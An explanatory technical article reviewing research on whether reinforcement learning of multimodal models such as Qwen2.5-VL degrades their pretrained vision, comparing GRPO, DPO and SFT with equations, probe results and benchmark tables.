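# Loss of pretrained visual ability in multimodal models trained by reinforcement learning, and brittleness on changed images

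## How a multimodal model sees, and what reinforcement learning changes in it

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Much of its ability to interpret images comes from its vision encoder, a network that developers train on very large image collections before connecting it to the language model. Many developers then train the combined model further by reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces answers, a program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make better-scored answers more likely. Developers now use this method to train models to solve problems about pictures and to operate software and robots.

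Researchers disagree about whether this further training damages the model's original vision. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that work through graphical user interfaces, describes a risk of "visual forgetting", in which aggressive updates that perfect one clicking behaviour may degrade general visual recognition. Such damage would explain why a trained policy (the model regarded as a rule for choosing actions) often does well on familiar screens but misses when a layout, font or zoom level changes slightly. But this failure has other possible causes, and the description "trained with RL" does not specify which weights the training changed.

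In a hypothetical example, a policy that operates an accounting program receives a screenshot and the instruction "save the invoice", and has to click the Save button. Throughout training, the button was near the lower right of the window and its label was in a sans-serif font. An update then moves the button to the upper left and changes the label to a serif font, and the policy misses the button.

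### From screenshot to click

Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, has the usual three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The projector is a small network that maps the encoder's features into the language model's input space. Qwen calls it a "merger", and other groups call it a "connector".

The encoder first cuts the screenshot into square patches. *ReLoop-UME* (2026), a paper on multimodal retrieval, reports that the 2-billion-parameter version uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels yields 80 × 50 = 4,000 patches. The encoder's 24 layers turn each patch into a list of numbers, its feature vector. The patches exchange information in every layer, so a patch's final vector reflects its surroundings as well as its own pixels. The projector then compresses each block of 2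 × 2 feature vectors into one "visual token" of 2,048 numbers, the vector length this language model uses. This leaves 1,000 visual tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors enter the language model's context in the same way as the vectors that stand for words. The model attends to the image vectors and the instruction together, and produces its answer one token at a time. Qwen3-VL adds a second route, called DeepStack, which takes features from three levels of the encoder, passes them through separate projectors and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model.

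For the accounting program, the model outputs a short text such as "click (750, 820)", which ordinary software converts into a mouse click. Qwen3-VL expresses positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 on each axis, regardless of image size. Suppose the old button was 128 pixels wide and 32 high, with its upper left corner at pixel (896, 640). Its centre is at (750, 820) on that scale, and the button fills exactly four of the thousand visual tokens.

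A change that a person would hardly notice can rearrange this input. If the button moves 16 pixels to the right, it spans five tokens instead of four. At half the size, it occupies only two tokens and fills half of each. Qwen's developers continued the encoder's training on images of varying resolution, which should make it tolerant of such changes, but the model has to learn this tolerance because the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

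### The reward and the update

The reward for a click often follows a simple rule. Hu and colleagues describe the usual one, which gives 1 if the predicted point falls inside the target's bounding box and 0 otherwise.

Many of the RL runs on multimodal models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The model, as it currently stands, samples a group of $G$ answers (training on such fresh samples is called on-policy). Answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

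$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Say the policy samples five clicks on the old screen: (750, 820), (712, 806), (750, 700), (430, 820) and (90, 60). The button spans 700 to 800 across and 800 to 840 down, so two of the clicks hit. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49. Each hit therefore has an advantage of 0.6 / 0.49 ≈ +1.22, and each miss has −0.4 / 0.49 ≈ −0.82. The five advantages sum to zero. (Code that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gives +1.10 and −0.73; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things on which the estimate depends.)

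The optimiser then changes the weights $\theta$ to increase the following objective, here in simplified form:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the changed weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Raising the probability of a hit, or lowering that of a miss, increases the sum. The clip limits this gain. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a hit's probability by more than 20 per cent does not increase the sum any further. The last term, the KL penalty, is zero when the model's output probabilities match those of a fixed reference model, normally the model from before RL, and grows as they diverge; $\beta$ sets its weight. *Vision-G1* (Zha, Zhou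 and colleagues, 2025) gives the full version for a vision-language model, which computes the ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages over the answer.

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If the policy wrote "the Save button is at the lower right" before a successful click, that sentence gets the same +1.22 as the coordinates, whether or not the sentence affected the coordinates.

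When all five clicks hit or all five miss, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) Such a group gives no information about which answers were better, and it contributes to the update only through the KL penalty, if the run has one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update is a direction from the wrong answers towards the right ones, multiplied by exactly the group's standard deviation. With two hits in five, that multiplier is 0.49, close to its maximum of 0.5.

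Their formula gives the probability that a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate. With groups of five, a policy that succeeds 40 per cent of the time wastes about 9 per cent of its groups, and one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time wastes 77 per cent. Prolonged training on a screen that the policy has mastered therefore does not necessarily keep changing its weights. It does if the trainer keeps replacing unanimous groups with mixed ones, as *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, does.

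### Which weights the update reaches

To turn advantages into weight changes, the training software computes a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would raise the objective. The calculation starts at the probabilities of the output tokens and works backwards through the language model to the visual tokens, then through the projector and into the encoder. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) measure the size of the gradient at each of the encoder's output features for other training objectives and draw the result over the image.

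GRPO has no term that directly rewards good visual features. The encoder's only training signal about the Save button is how different features would have changed the probability of those five clicks.

Whether RL updates the encoder's weights is a separate setting. *Z-1* (2026), a paper on robot policies, has two configurations that share the same samples, advantages and GRPO objective and differ only in which parameters they update. One trains only the module that outputs movements, while the other also trains the vision-language backbone. *One RL to See Them All* (2025) set up the same RL run in three versions, training only the language model, only the encoder, or everything. It then froze the encoder and projector for its main experiments.

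Freezing the encoder is common. Zha and colleagues tuned only the language part of Qwen2.5-VL. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) states that the model's developers had also kept the encoder frozen after pretraining, during both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). SFT trains the model to imitate given answers, while DPO, which some authors count as RL, trains it on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

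If the encoder and every projector stay frozen, a given screenshot produces exactly the same visual tokens before and after RL. The accounting policy might still have become worse at reading a serif label, but the cause would have to be in the language model. Freezing the encoder but training the projector guarantees less, because the projector can learn to discard or distort the encoder's output.

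With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a layer's output can change even though its original weights are "frozen". LoRA leaves an original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The rank $r$ sets how thin they are. At $r = 32$, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix gets 64,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026), on robotic endoscopy, is unusually clear that "frozen" refers to the original pretrained tensors. It trains OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA, a robot policy built on a vision-language model that outputs actions), with adapters in the language layers, the projector and the vision encoder. For two other robot models, π0 and π0.5, it freezes the visual modules entirely. Knowing only that a run "used LoRA" is therefore not enough to tell whether the encoder's features could change.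 Low rank also limits the number of directions in which a layer can change, but not how far it can move in them.

### What "aggressive" can mean

Warnings about forgetting usually concern "aggressive" or "prolonged" RL, but neither word has an agreed threshold. A trainer can set the learning rate, the number of steps, the share of the weights that may change, the strength of the KL penalty and the breadth of the data.

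The learning rate and the number of updates together limit how far training can move a model's weights. *DAPO*, which trains a text-only model on mathematics, uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, as does *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (2025). With an optimiser like Adam, which rescales the gradient of each weight, each update at that rate moves a weight by roughly one millionth. Two thousand updates could shift it by about 0.002 if they all pushed the same way, but the shift is usually much smaller. A learning rate ten times higher would allow ten times the shift over the same number of updates.

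Step counts from different runs are hard to compare. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) trains for 2,000 steps on two processors, each with a batch of one prompt. *DAPO* samples 16 answers to each of 512 prompts in a single round, 8,192 answers in all, and makes 16 updates from them.

Full-parameter training lets the optimiser change every weight, including the encoder's, whereas LoRA or freezing would restrict the updates. The KL penalty also restrains the model, but trainers often weaken or remove it. *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* sets its coefficient to a deliberately small 10⁻⁶. *DAPO* drops the term, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Clipping measures change only from the model that produced the latest samples, and that model is updated every round, so many small permitted changes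 can still add up to a large one. Even a strong KL penalty compares output probabilities on the training prompts, so it only indirectly constrains changes to the encoder's features or to performance on earlier tasks that those prompts never exercise.

Narrow training data is perhaps the easiest setting to overlook. Zha and colleagues drew their questions from 46 datasets, including charts, maps, medical images and web pages, while the accounting policy was trained on one window of one program. Even with a modest learning rate and a firm KL penalty, a run like that would not reward the model for reading a label in any other font.

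### Four explanations for one missed click

Suppose that after the program's update, the policy clicks at (750, 820), where the button used to be. The miss could have at least four causes, and people tend not to distinguish them.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability through training on something else. An example would be a model that could find the word "Save" in a serif font at the upper left of an image before the new training but can't afterward. Showing that this happened requires testing the model both before and after that training.

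Representation drift is a weaker notion. It means a change in the network's internal features, whether or not the network loses any ability. The visual tokens for the label might be quite different after RL while the policy still reads it equally well, because the language model changed along with them. Researchers often measure drift with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the geometric similarity of two sets of features from 0 to 1. Roughly, it measures whether images that were close together under the old encoder still are under the new one. To find out what information the features hold, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the frozen features as input, for example to distinguish "Save" from "Send" in serif type. If CKA is low but the probe still succeeds, the encoder has changed but kept that information.

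Alternatively, the policy may have lost no visual ability and instead learned a shortcut, a rule that works in training for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. On the old screen, "click at (750, 820)" and "find the word Save and click on it" earn the same reward, and GRPO strengthens whichever of them produced the hits. A policy that learned the position could probably still read the new label if asked. The click on the old spot suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove it, because a model that could no longer read the label might click there too.

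Finally, the original model might have missed the new button too. Brittleness is failure on an input changed in a way that should not alter the answer (the font), or that should alter it in a known way (the position). It predates the present kind of RL training. Hu and colleagues recall that recorded automation scripts broke when a button shifted, and that later agents, small networks trained by RL in synthetic environments, often overfitted to particular layouts. The scripts had no visual ability, so their brittleness could not have come from losing it. Only running the original model on the same changed screens can show how much of the brittleness RL added.

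These explanations can be true at the same time, and one may lead to another. Once a policy has learned the position, its reward no longer depends on reading the label, so other updates could weaken that ability without lowering the reward.

### Three views

One view is that hard or prolonged RL erodes the visual ability a model gained in pretraining, and that this causes some of the failures on changed images. A second view, represented by Song and colleagues, is that RL preserves or even improves the vision encoder's features, at least compared with SFT. A third is that RL mainly changes how the language model uses the encoder's output, for better or worse, and that the encoder itself matters much less to the outcome.

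## The case that prolonged reinforcement learning erodes visual ability

The argument for erosion is that a correctness reward does not preserve visual abilities the policy can succeed without. If the accounting policy clicks the Save button correctly by relying on its position, the weights it uses to tell a serif "Save" from a serif "Send" can change without affecting the reward.

### How an ability can fade while the reward holds

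One might expect such weights to stay as they are, since the reward doesn't push on them. But a neural network computes many things with the same weights. Let $a$ measure a visual ability on which the reward depends, such as judging positions on the screen, and let $b$ measure one on which it does not, such as reading serif letters. A small step of size $\eta$ that increases the expected reward $J$ moves the weights $\theta$ along the gradient of $a$. To first order, this changes $b$ by

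$$\Delta b \;\approx\; \eta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial a}\;\nabla_\theta a\cdot\nabla_\theta b$$

When the dot product is positive, the two abilities improve in similar directions, so training on $a$ also improves $b$. When it is negative, $b$ declines, and nothing in the next gradient restores it because the reward doesn't depend on $b$. If the task required both abilities, a decline in $b$ would lower the reward and the optimiser would correct it.

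The argument so far shows only that harm is possible. Noise makes it more likely. GRPO estimates its gradient from a handful of answers per prompt, so each update has a random component. If pretraining left $b$ close to the best value that nearby weights can give, random movement mostly lowers it, by an amount that grows with the square of the distance moved. In a random walk, the squared distance is proportional to the number of steps and to the square of the step size. Twice as many updates would then do about twice the damage, and a learning rate ten times higher would do a hundred times the damage. This model is rough, because pretraining does not put every ability at a peak, but it explains why the warnings concern "prolonged" and "aggressive" training.

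A KL penalty, computed on the training prompts, restrains this movement only indirectly.

The same algebra applies to the weights of the language model, which interprets the visual tokens. The claim that RL erodes vision can therefore mean that the whole model gets worse at some visual tasks or, more narrowly, that the encoder's features get worse. Most of the evidence concerns only the broader claim.

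### Four hundred steps on geometry problems

The most direct evidence comes from *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 400 GRPO steps on Geometry3K, a collection of about 3,000 geometry problems with diagrams, and left the vision encoder trainable. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the required format. The learning rate of 10⁻⁶, KL coefficient of 0.01 and five answers per prompt were ordinary settings. But each step used 512 prompts, so the model produced about a million answers and was trained on every problem dozens of times. The training was run twice, with a new data order and new samples each time.

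They then tested grounding, which means finding in the image the thing that a question refers to. The test has 600 pairs of coordinate plots. Both plots in a pair come with the same question, such as a request for the x-coordinate of a point labelled K8, but they differ in one fact. K8 might lie at (−1, −1) in one plot and at (6, −1) in the other. With $C = 1$ for a correct answer and $C = 0$ for a wrong one, pair accuracy over $N$ pairs is

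$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

A model that ignores the image scores zero. It receives the same question twice and gives the same answer twice, because the test always takes the most probable token. The correct answers differ, so at least one $C$ in each pair is 0, which makes the product 0. Under ordinary accuracy, the same model would earn credit whenever its repeated answer was right. When tested without the images, models scored 0.000, and a 72-billion-parameter model that worked from captions scored at most 0.054.

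The table sets pair accuracy beside accuracy on 601 held-out geometry problems, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Run | Step | Grounding change from base | Grounding pair accuracy | Geometry accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | – | 0.455 [0.415, 0.495] | 0.175 [0.145, 0.206] |
| First | 100 | +0.022 [−0.008, 0.052] | 0.477 [0.437, 0.517] | 0.431 [0.393, 0.471] |
| First | 150 | +0.010 [−0.020, 0.040] | 0.465 [0.425, 0.505] | 0.463 [0.424, 0.504] |
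| First | 200 | −0.005 [−0.035, 0.025] | 0.450 [0.412, 0.490] | 0.483 [0.444, 0.524] |
| First | 300 | −0.015 [−0.047, 0.017] | 0.440 [0.400, 0.480] | 0.464 [0.424, 0.506] |
| First | 400 | −0.048 [−0.082, −0.017] | 0.407 [0.367, 0.447] | 0.436 [0.398, 0.474] |
| Second | 100 | +0.010 [−0.020, 0.040] | 0.465 [0.425, 0.505] | 0.428 [0.389, 0.468] |
| Second | 150 | +0.013 [−0.020, 0.047] | 0.468 [0.428, 0.508] | 0.446 [0.404, 0.488] |
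| Second | 200 | −0.008 [−0.042, 0.025] | 0.447 [0.407, 0.487] | 0.496 [0.454, 0.537] |
| Second | 300 | −0.055 [−0.090, −0.018] | 0.400 [0.362, 0.438] | 0.449 [0.409, 0.488] |
| Second | 400 | −0.042 [−0.078, −0.005] | 0.413 [0.373, 0.453] | 0.453 [0.411, 0.493] |

Geometry accuracy more than doubled, while grounding ended lower than it started. The base model solved 273 of the 600 pairs, and the two runs finished at 244 and 248. From step 100, pair accuracy fell by 0.070 (interval 0.043 to 0.098) in the first run and by 0.052 (0.020 to 0.083) in the second. Ye and colleagues call this "grounding corrosion".

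The loss is fairly small and slow to appear. In the first run, the interval for the change from the base model excludes zero only at step 400. The intervals reflect only the choice of test pairs, so they do not measure how much a third run might differ.

Geometry accuracy itself peaked at step 200 and then fell by 0.047 and 0.043. The erosion argument does not predict this, since training rewarded solving geometry problems. Overfitting to a small training set could explain the drop, and might account for part of the grounding loss too. Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, the geometry score barely changed, even though 70 problems went from wrong to right and 67 from right to wrong.

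### The missing comparison with a frozen encoder

Attributing the loss to the encoder would require a run of the same length in which the encoder was frozen and the model kept its grounding, but Ye and colleagues did not do one. Their frozen-encoder runs on the 3B model lasted 100 steps, used a filtered set of 1,288 problems and rewarded only correctness. The long runs changed the length, encoder setting, data filter and reward together, so the group acknowledges that the result can be attributed only to the whole training recipe.

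At step 100, where a rough comparison is possible, training the encoder made no visible difference to grounding. Grounding had risen by 0.022 and 0.010 in the two runs that trained the encoder, and by an average of 0.018 in three runs that did not.

Another set of runs gives more reason for caution, because the encoder and projector were frozen and so the encoder could not have changed. The group trained the 3B model for 100 steps on geometry questions with a blank gray canvas in place of every diagram. Even this training recovers about half of the benchmark gain. When tested with real images, the three resulting models failed 51, 49 and 45 grounding pairs that the base model had solved, and solved 24, 22 and 23 that it had failed. With a later version of the group's answer-matching code, the losses are 48, 47 and 43.

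The three runs lost largely the same pairs. Of the 59 pairs that at least one run lost, all three lost 39, an overlap of 0.66, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets of the same sizes. All three runs got 40 of the plots in the lost pairs wrong, and on 39 of those they gave the same wrong answer. The most common of these, given 14 times, was 1 when the correct answer was −1. Of the 39 answers, 15 have the sign flipped and 21 are one too high (skipping zero), with some fitting both descriptions. On 29 of the 39 plots, at least one model trained on real diagrams made the same mistake.

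The base model had answered these questions correctly from the same visual tokens, so the tokens still held the information it had used. Training had changed how the language model handled them. Geometry answers are mostly lengths and angles, so training may have taught the model to favour positive numbers, though that is only a guess.

The long runs show a loss of grounding in a small model under one recipe, but they don't show encoder damage. If they turned out to have lost mostly the same pairs as the gray-trained runs, that would suggest that the language model caused the loss in the long runs too. Training doesn't always reduce grounding. The 7-billion-parameter version, trained for 100 steps on real diagrams with a frozen encoder, gained 0.035 on the same test (interval 0.013 to 0.058).

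### Segmentation after training on reasoning alone

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, found a larger loss in that larger model. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 500 steps with no KL penalty on ThinkLite-VL-70k, a set of about 70,000 questions that involve mathematics, charts and natural images. Its score fell from 65.13 to 57.58 on LISA, a segmentation benchmark in which the model must locate what an indirect description refers to. Scores rose on seven of the eight other benchmarks, including MathVerse, which tests mathematics with diagrams (26.29 to 40.74), and MMBench, a general visual test (71.82 to 77.84). The score on OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images, slipped from 39.49 to 38.55. These results could reflect the neglect of one unrewarded skill and are unlikely to reflect a general loss of visual ability.

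The training was much shorter than Ye's long runs, using 64 answers per update and 32,000 in all, about a thirtieth as many as each of those runs. The peak learning rate was the same, 10⁻⁶. After about 100 steps, the model already did worse than the base model on the perception task, so narrow rewards may matter more than the length of training.

If that is right, adding a reward for locating things should prevent the loss. Phan and colleagues tested this by adding RefCOCO, a dataset that asks for a box around a described object, and rewarding the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. They also added supervised examples of reading text. All five variants trained with such "replay" data scored between 64.82 and 67.24 on LISA. The highest score came from their own method, RECAP, which keeps shifting weight during training towards objectives that are still improving or fluctuating.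 These results fit the erosion argument well, but RefCOCO exercises almost the same skill that LISA tests, so the model may have relearned that skill from the replay data instead of retaining it from pretraining.

Part of the drop may also be unrelated to vision. The reasoning-only model learned to write out its thoughts before answering, which may hurt on tasks that need only a quick look. When the group rewarded written reasoning on every task, including segmentation, the model's reasoning on segmentation shrank from several hundred characters to almost none. They concluded that encouraging long rationales can harm such tasks. Answer format also complicates the comparison. Vision-R1-7B, a public reasoning model, scores 0.00 on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams. Random guessing would do better, so the scoring program probably could not match the model's answers to the options.

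Phan and colleagues also compared public reasoning models with their base models. Those built on Qwen2.5-VL generally did worse than their base models on perception and robustness tests. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, whose developers rewarded a wider range of abilities, scored close to its base model. Because the developers used different data and methods, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of RL.

### Forgetting across a sequence of visual tasks

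In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) give more detailed evidence on how models trained with GRPO forget earlier learning. They split the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, a collection of unusual renderings of everyday objects, into ten tasks of 20 classes. Qwen2-VL-2B learned the tasks one after another from five labelled images per class, without seeing earlier data again. They measured forgetting as the average drop from each task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

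Forgetting under GRPO was 20.0 percentage points, half the 39.8 points under SFT. GRPO's final accuracy over all classes was 74.7 per cent, compared with 91.5 per cent when it trained on all the classes together. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that earlier classifiers tended to misclassify, forgetting under GRPO was 28.9 points with ten tasks and 48.1 with twenty. The 7-billion-parameter model also forgot in object detection. In one example, it located a bicycle after the first task, but after the last task its output listed a traffic light, a person and a car, but not the bicycle.

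The group then looked for the cause in the sampled answers. For each answer, they measured how far the model's token probabilities had moved since the end of the previous task. Answers with the same reward differed greatly in this drift, and the differences grew over successive tasks. GRPO reinforces correct answers equally however much they drift, as the erosion argument assumes.

To test whether drift affects forgetting, Lou and colleagues changed the rewards in groups where every answer was correct. One variant gave zero reward to answers that had drifted more than the group's average, and forgetting decreased. The opposite variant rewarded only those high-drift answers, and forgetting got markedly worse. Plain GRPO gets no training signal from these groups, so both variants added one, but the contrast between them is still good evidence that drift contributes to forgetting.

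Their remedy, Retention-aware Policy Optimization (RaPO), turns the low-drift preference into a graded bonus:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,e^{-\alpha \bar D}$$

Here $\bar D$ is the answer's average drift per token, with negative values set to zero. With the group's settings of $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 20$, an answer with no drift gets a bonus of 0.5, and one with a drift of 0.05 gets 0.18. On ImageNet-R, this bonus alone reduced forgetting from 20.0 points to 8.4. A second component keeps the scale of the advantages steady across tasks. With both components, forgetting fell to 4.7 points and final accuracy rose to 85.9 per cent.

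These experiments are only indirect evidence about pretrained vision, though, because the model mostly forgot what it had learned in earlier rounds of RL. When the visual style changed but the categories stayed the same, forgetting under GRPO was only 0.3 points over the six styles of DomainNet and 0.6 over the four of Office-Home. Lou and colleagues attribute the difference to confusion between old and new categories, which cannot arise when the categories are fixed. If the model's visual features had been decaying, it should also have become worse on the earlier styles. Neither Lou's group nor Phan's specifies whether it updated the vision encoder.

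### An older account: representation collapse

Researchers had seen RL degrade a network's features well before anyone applied GRPO to multimodal models, first in agents that learn to estimate the value of actions. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) then found the problem in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO takes its clipping. They trained agents on six Atari games and four simulated walking and running tasks, and tracked the policy network's "feature rank", the smallest number of dimensions that captures 99 per cent of the variance in its last hidden layer.

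The rank eventually declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight configurations of the movement tasks. Reusing each batch of experience for more updates hastened the decline. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the movement tasks. By then most neurons in the feature layer no longer responded to any input, so the agent chose its actions with the same probabilities whatever was on the screen.

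Clipping should have prevented such drastic changes, and Moalla and colleagues explain why it didn't. Suppose only one feature survives, with a value of 1 in state $x$ and 2 in state $y$. An update that makes an action more likely in $x$ increases the action's weight on that feature, so it also makes the action more likely in $y$. Once the probability in $y$ reaches the clipping limit, updates computed on $y$ stop, but updates computed on $x$ keep raising it. In the earlier formula, the dot product is large because the gradients for different states are aligned. Penalizing changes in the features themselves, which the group calls Proximal Feature Optimization, raised the rank and prevented the collapse in two of the games.

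Those agents were small networks without Transformer layers or normalisation, trained from scratch with RL. Multimodal models start RL with pretrained features and typically train at much smaller learning rates, so the same collapse need not occur.

More recently, *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) looked for this effect in language models across several kinds of further training on text. It describes a target score that keeps improving while the effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions the activations really use) falls and later learning gets harder.

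The closest multimodal test is *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), which examines web agents. In a 4-billion-parameter model, a learning rate in the middle of the tested range degraded the agent and collapsed the effective rank at layer 35, late in the network. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the rank there fell to about two, yet the most probable outputs mostly stayed the same, with agreement between 0.78 and 0.95. At the highest learning rate, agreement broke down while the rank remained high. Rank collapse and behavioural failure can therefore occur separately. These measurements concern late layers of the language model, and no one seems to have published measurements of feature rank in a vision encoder over a long RL run.

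## The case that reinforcement learning preserves or improves the vision encoder

Feature rank gives only indirect evidence about an encoder. A more direct test is to take the encoder out of the trained model and measure how well it supports ordinary vision tasks. Song and colleagues ran this test, and their results are the main evidence for the view that RL makes multimodal models see better than SFT does. Proponents of this view claim that RL changes the encoder less than SFT does, or in more useful directions, not that RL leaves it unchanged. Their claim only compares the two training methods, so it could be true even if both made the encoder worse.

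### Preference training against supervised training

Most of these experiments used DPO. The group connected Qwen2.5 language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to encoders of 86 million to 1 billion parameters from SigLIP2, a Google family pretrained on captioned images. They trained each combined model, encoder included, on 3.2 million examples of questions, dialogues and captions. They then trained one copy with SFT and another with DPO on the same 20,000 examples, again updating every weight.

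Each of those examples has an image, a question, a chosen answer $y^c$ and a rejected answer $y^r$. SFT raises the probability of the chosen answer and ignores the other. DPO minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Because these answer pairs are fixed, findings about DPO carry over to GRPO only if sampling from the current model makes no difference.

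The DPO copies did better than the SFT copies on average over 16 benchmarks, mostly because of tests that require seeing detail. With the 3-billion-parameter language model and the second-smallest encoder, DPO led by 4.2 points on reading text and charts and by 2.4 on questions that depend mainly on perception, but by only 0.3 on questions that draw on knowledge. More than half of the 4.2 points came from ChartQA alone, where DPO scored 65.4 and SFT scored 55.1. The lead also varied with the training data. With a larger encoder, DPO led overall by 1.7 points with the original examples, but by 0.5 with only those whose chosen answer had fewer than 30 words, which suit SFT better.

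A lead on chart reading does not have to come from the encoder. In a side experiment, the group compared a public model trained with PPO against an SFT version of the same model, LLaVA-1.0-7B. PPO led by 3.2 points on text and charts, its largest margin, although the code behind that model freezes the vision encoder. (The PPO model also learned from a larger reward model, which complicates the comparison.)

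### What the detached encoders could do

Song and colleagues tested the encoder separately by detaching it and its projector from the language model, freezing both, and training a linear probe to classify ImageNet photographs by the object they show. For the encoder trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the probe scored 50.51 per cent after DPO and 48.53 per cent after SFT. The gap was similar, 1.83 points, for a larger encoder trained with the 3-billion-parameter model. These scores come from a quick protocol that used a random subset of 50,000 images, so they are not comparable with published accuracies for the original SigLIP2.

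The second probe tested whether the features record where things are. A small two-layer network labeled each patch of the scenes in ADE20K, a segmentation dataset, using the frozen features. DPO beat SFT for all six encoders, by 1.08 points for one encoder from CLIP, an older family also pretrained on images with captions.

The size of the language model attached during training affected the encoder more than the choice between DPO and SFT did. Under DPO, an encoder trained with the 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.4 points higher on ImageNet than the same encoder trained with the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The group attributes this to the larger language model providing a more informative gradient to the encoder.

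They also drew the gradients as maps over the image. In one example, the question is whether the window has curtains. Both answers say yes, but one then describes a floral pattern and the other describes white curtains. The SFT gradient was scattered across the picture, while the DPO gradient was concentrated on the regions relevant to the question. The loss function partly explains this. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and the tokens before the first difference contribute equally to both answers, so they cancel in the DPO loss. This leaves only the description of the curtains to drive the update, whereas SFT also trains on the shared opening. When the task was to describe the whole photo, the two gradients were about equally spread out.

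The maps are selected examples, each from a short training run on a single question, so they illustrate a possible mechanism more than they measure it. If the mechanism is real, it depends on DPO's paired answers. GRPO also contrasts good answers with bad ones, but it samples them freely, so they may differ from the first word onward.

### The GRPO test and its missing baseline

The group therefore repeated the comparison with GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with each method for 1,500 steps to draw boxes around described objects, using code that updates the encoder.

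| Further training | Average of 16 benchmarks | ImageNet probe | Segmentation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 52.01 | 33.71 |
| GRPO | 65.9 | 53.94 | 35.54 |

GRPO leads in every column, but neither this table nor the other vision-only results, including those in the appendices, give scores for the model before this training. The 1.93-point lead on ImageNet could therefore mean that GRPO improved the encoder or that it damaged the encoder less than SFT did. If the original encoder would have scored 53, GRPO raised the score by about 0.9 points and SFT lowered it by about 1.0. If it would have scored 55, GRPO lowered the score by about 1.1 points and SFT by about 3.0.

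In the same paper, a DPO model outscored SFT but still lost some of its abilities. The group increased the amount of preference data and kept the other settings fixed. The DPO model's benchmark average rose from 61.0 with 20,000 pairs to 61.4 with 60,000, then fell to 54.7 with 150,000. Its score on text and charts dropped from 64.0 with 60,000 pairs to 50.1 with 150,000. SFT also declined with more data and never caught up. The group suggests that a learning rate or weight decay suited to longer training might reduce the loss. The language model may be responsible for much of it.

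### PIVOT and the original encoders

Song and colleagues do compare against original encoders in another experiment. They turned their training procedure into a recipe for improving encoders, Preference-Instructed Vision Optimization (PIVOT). It attaches an existing encoder to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and trains the pair, first on about 3 million supervised examples and then on the 20,000 preference pairs with DPO. The training takes 18 hours on eight H100 processors. The recipe then discards the language model and keeps the encoder.

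To evaluate the encoder, the group froze it, connected it to a fresh language model, and trained only the new projector and language model on 737,000 examples. They did the same with the original encoder and with one trained with SFT instead of DPO in the last stage. The scores are averages over the 16 benchmarks.

| Encoder | Original | Supervised stage, then SFT | Supervised stage, then DPO (PIVOT) |
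|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP1, 400 million parameters | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP2, 400 million | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
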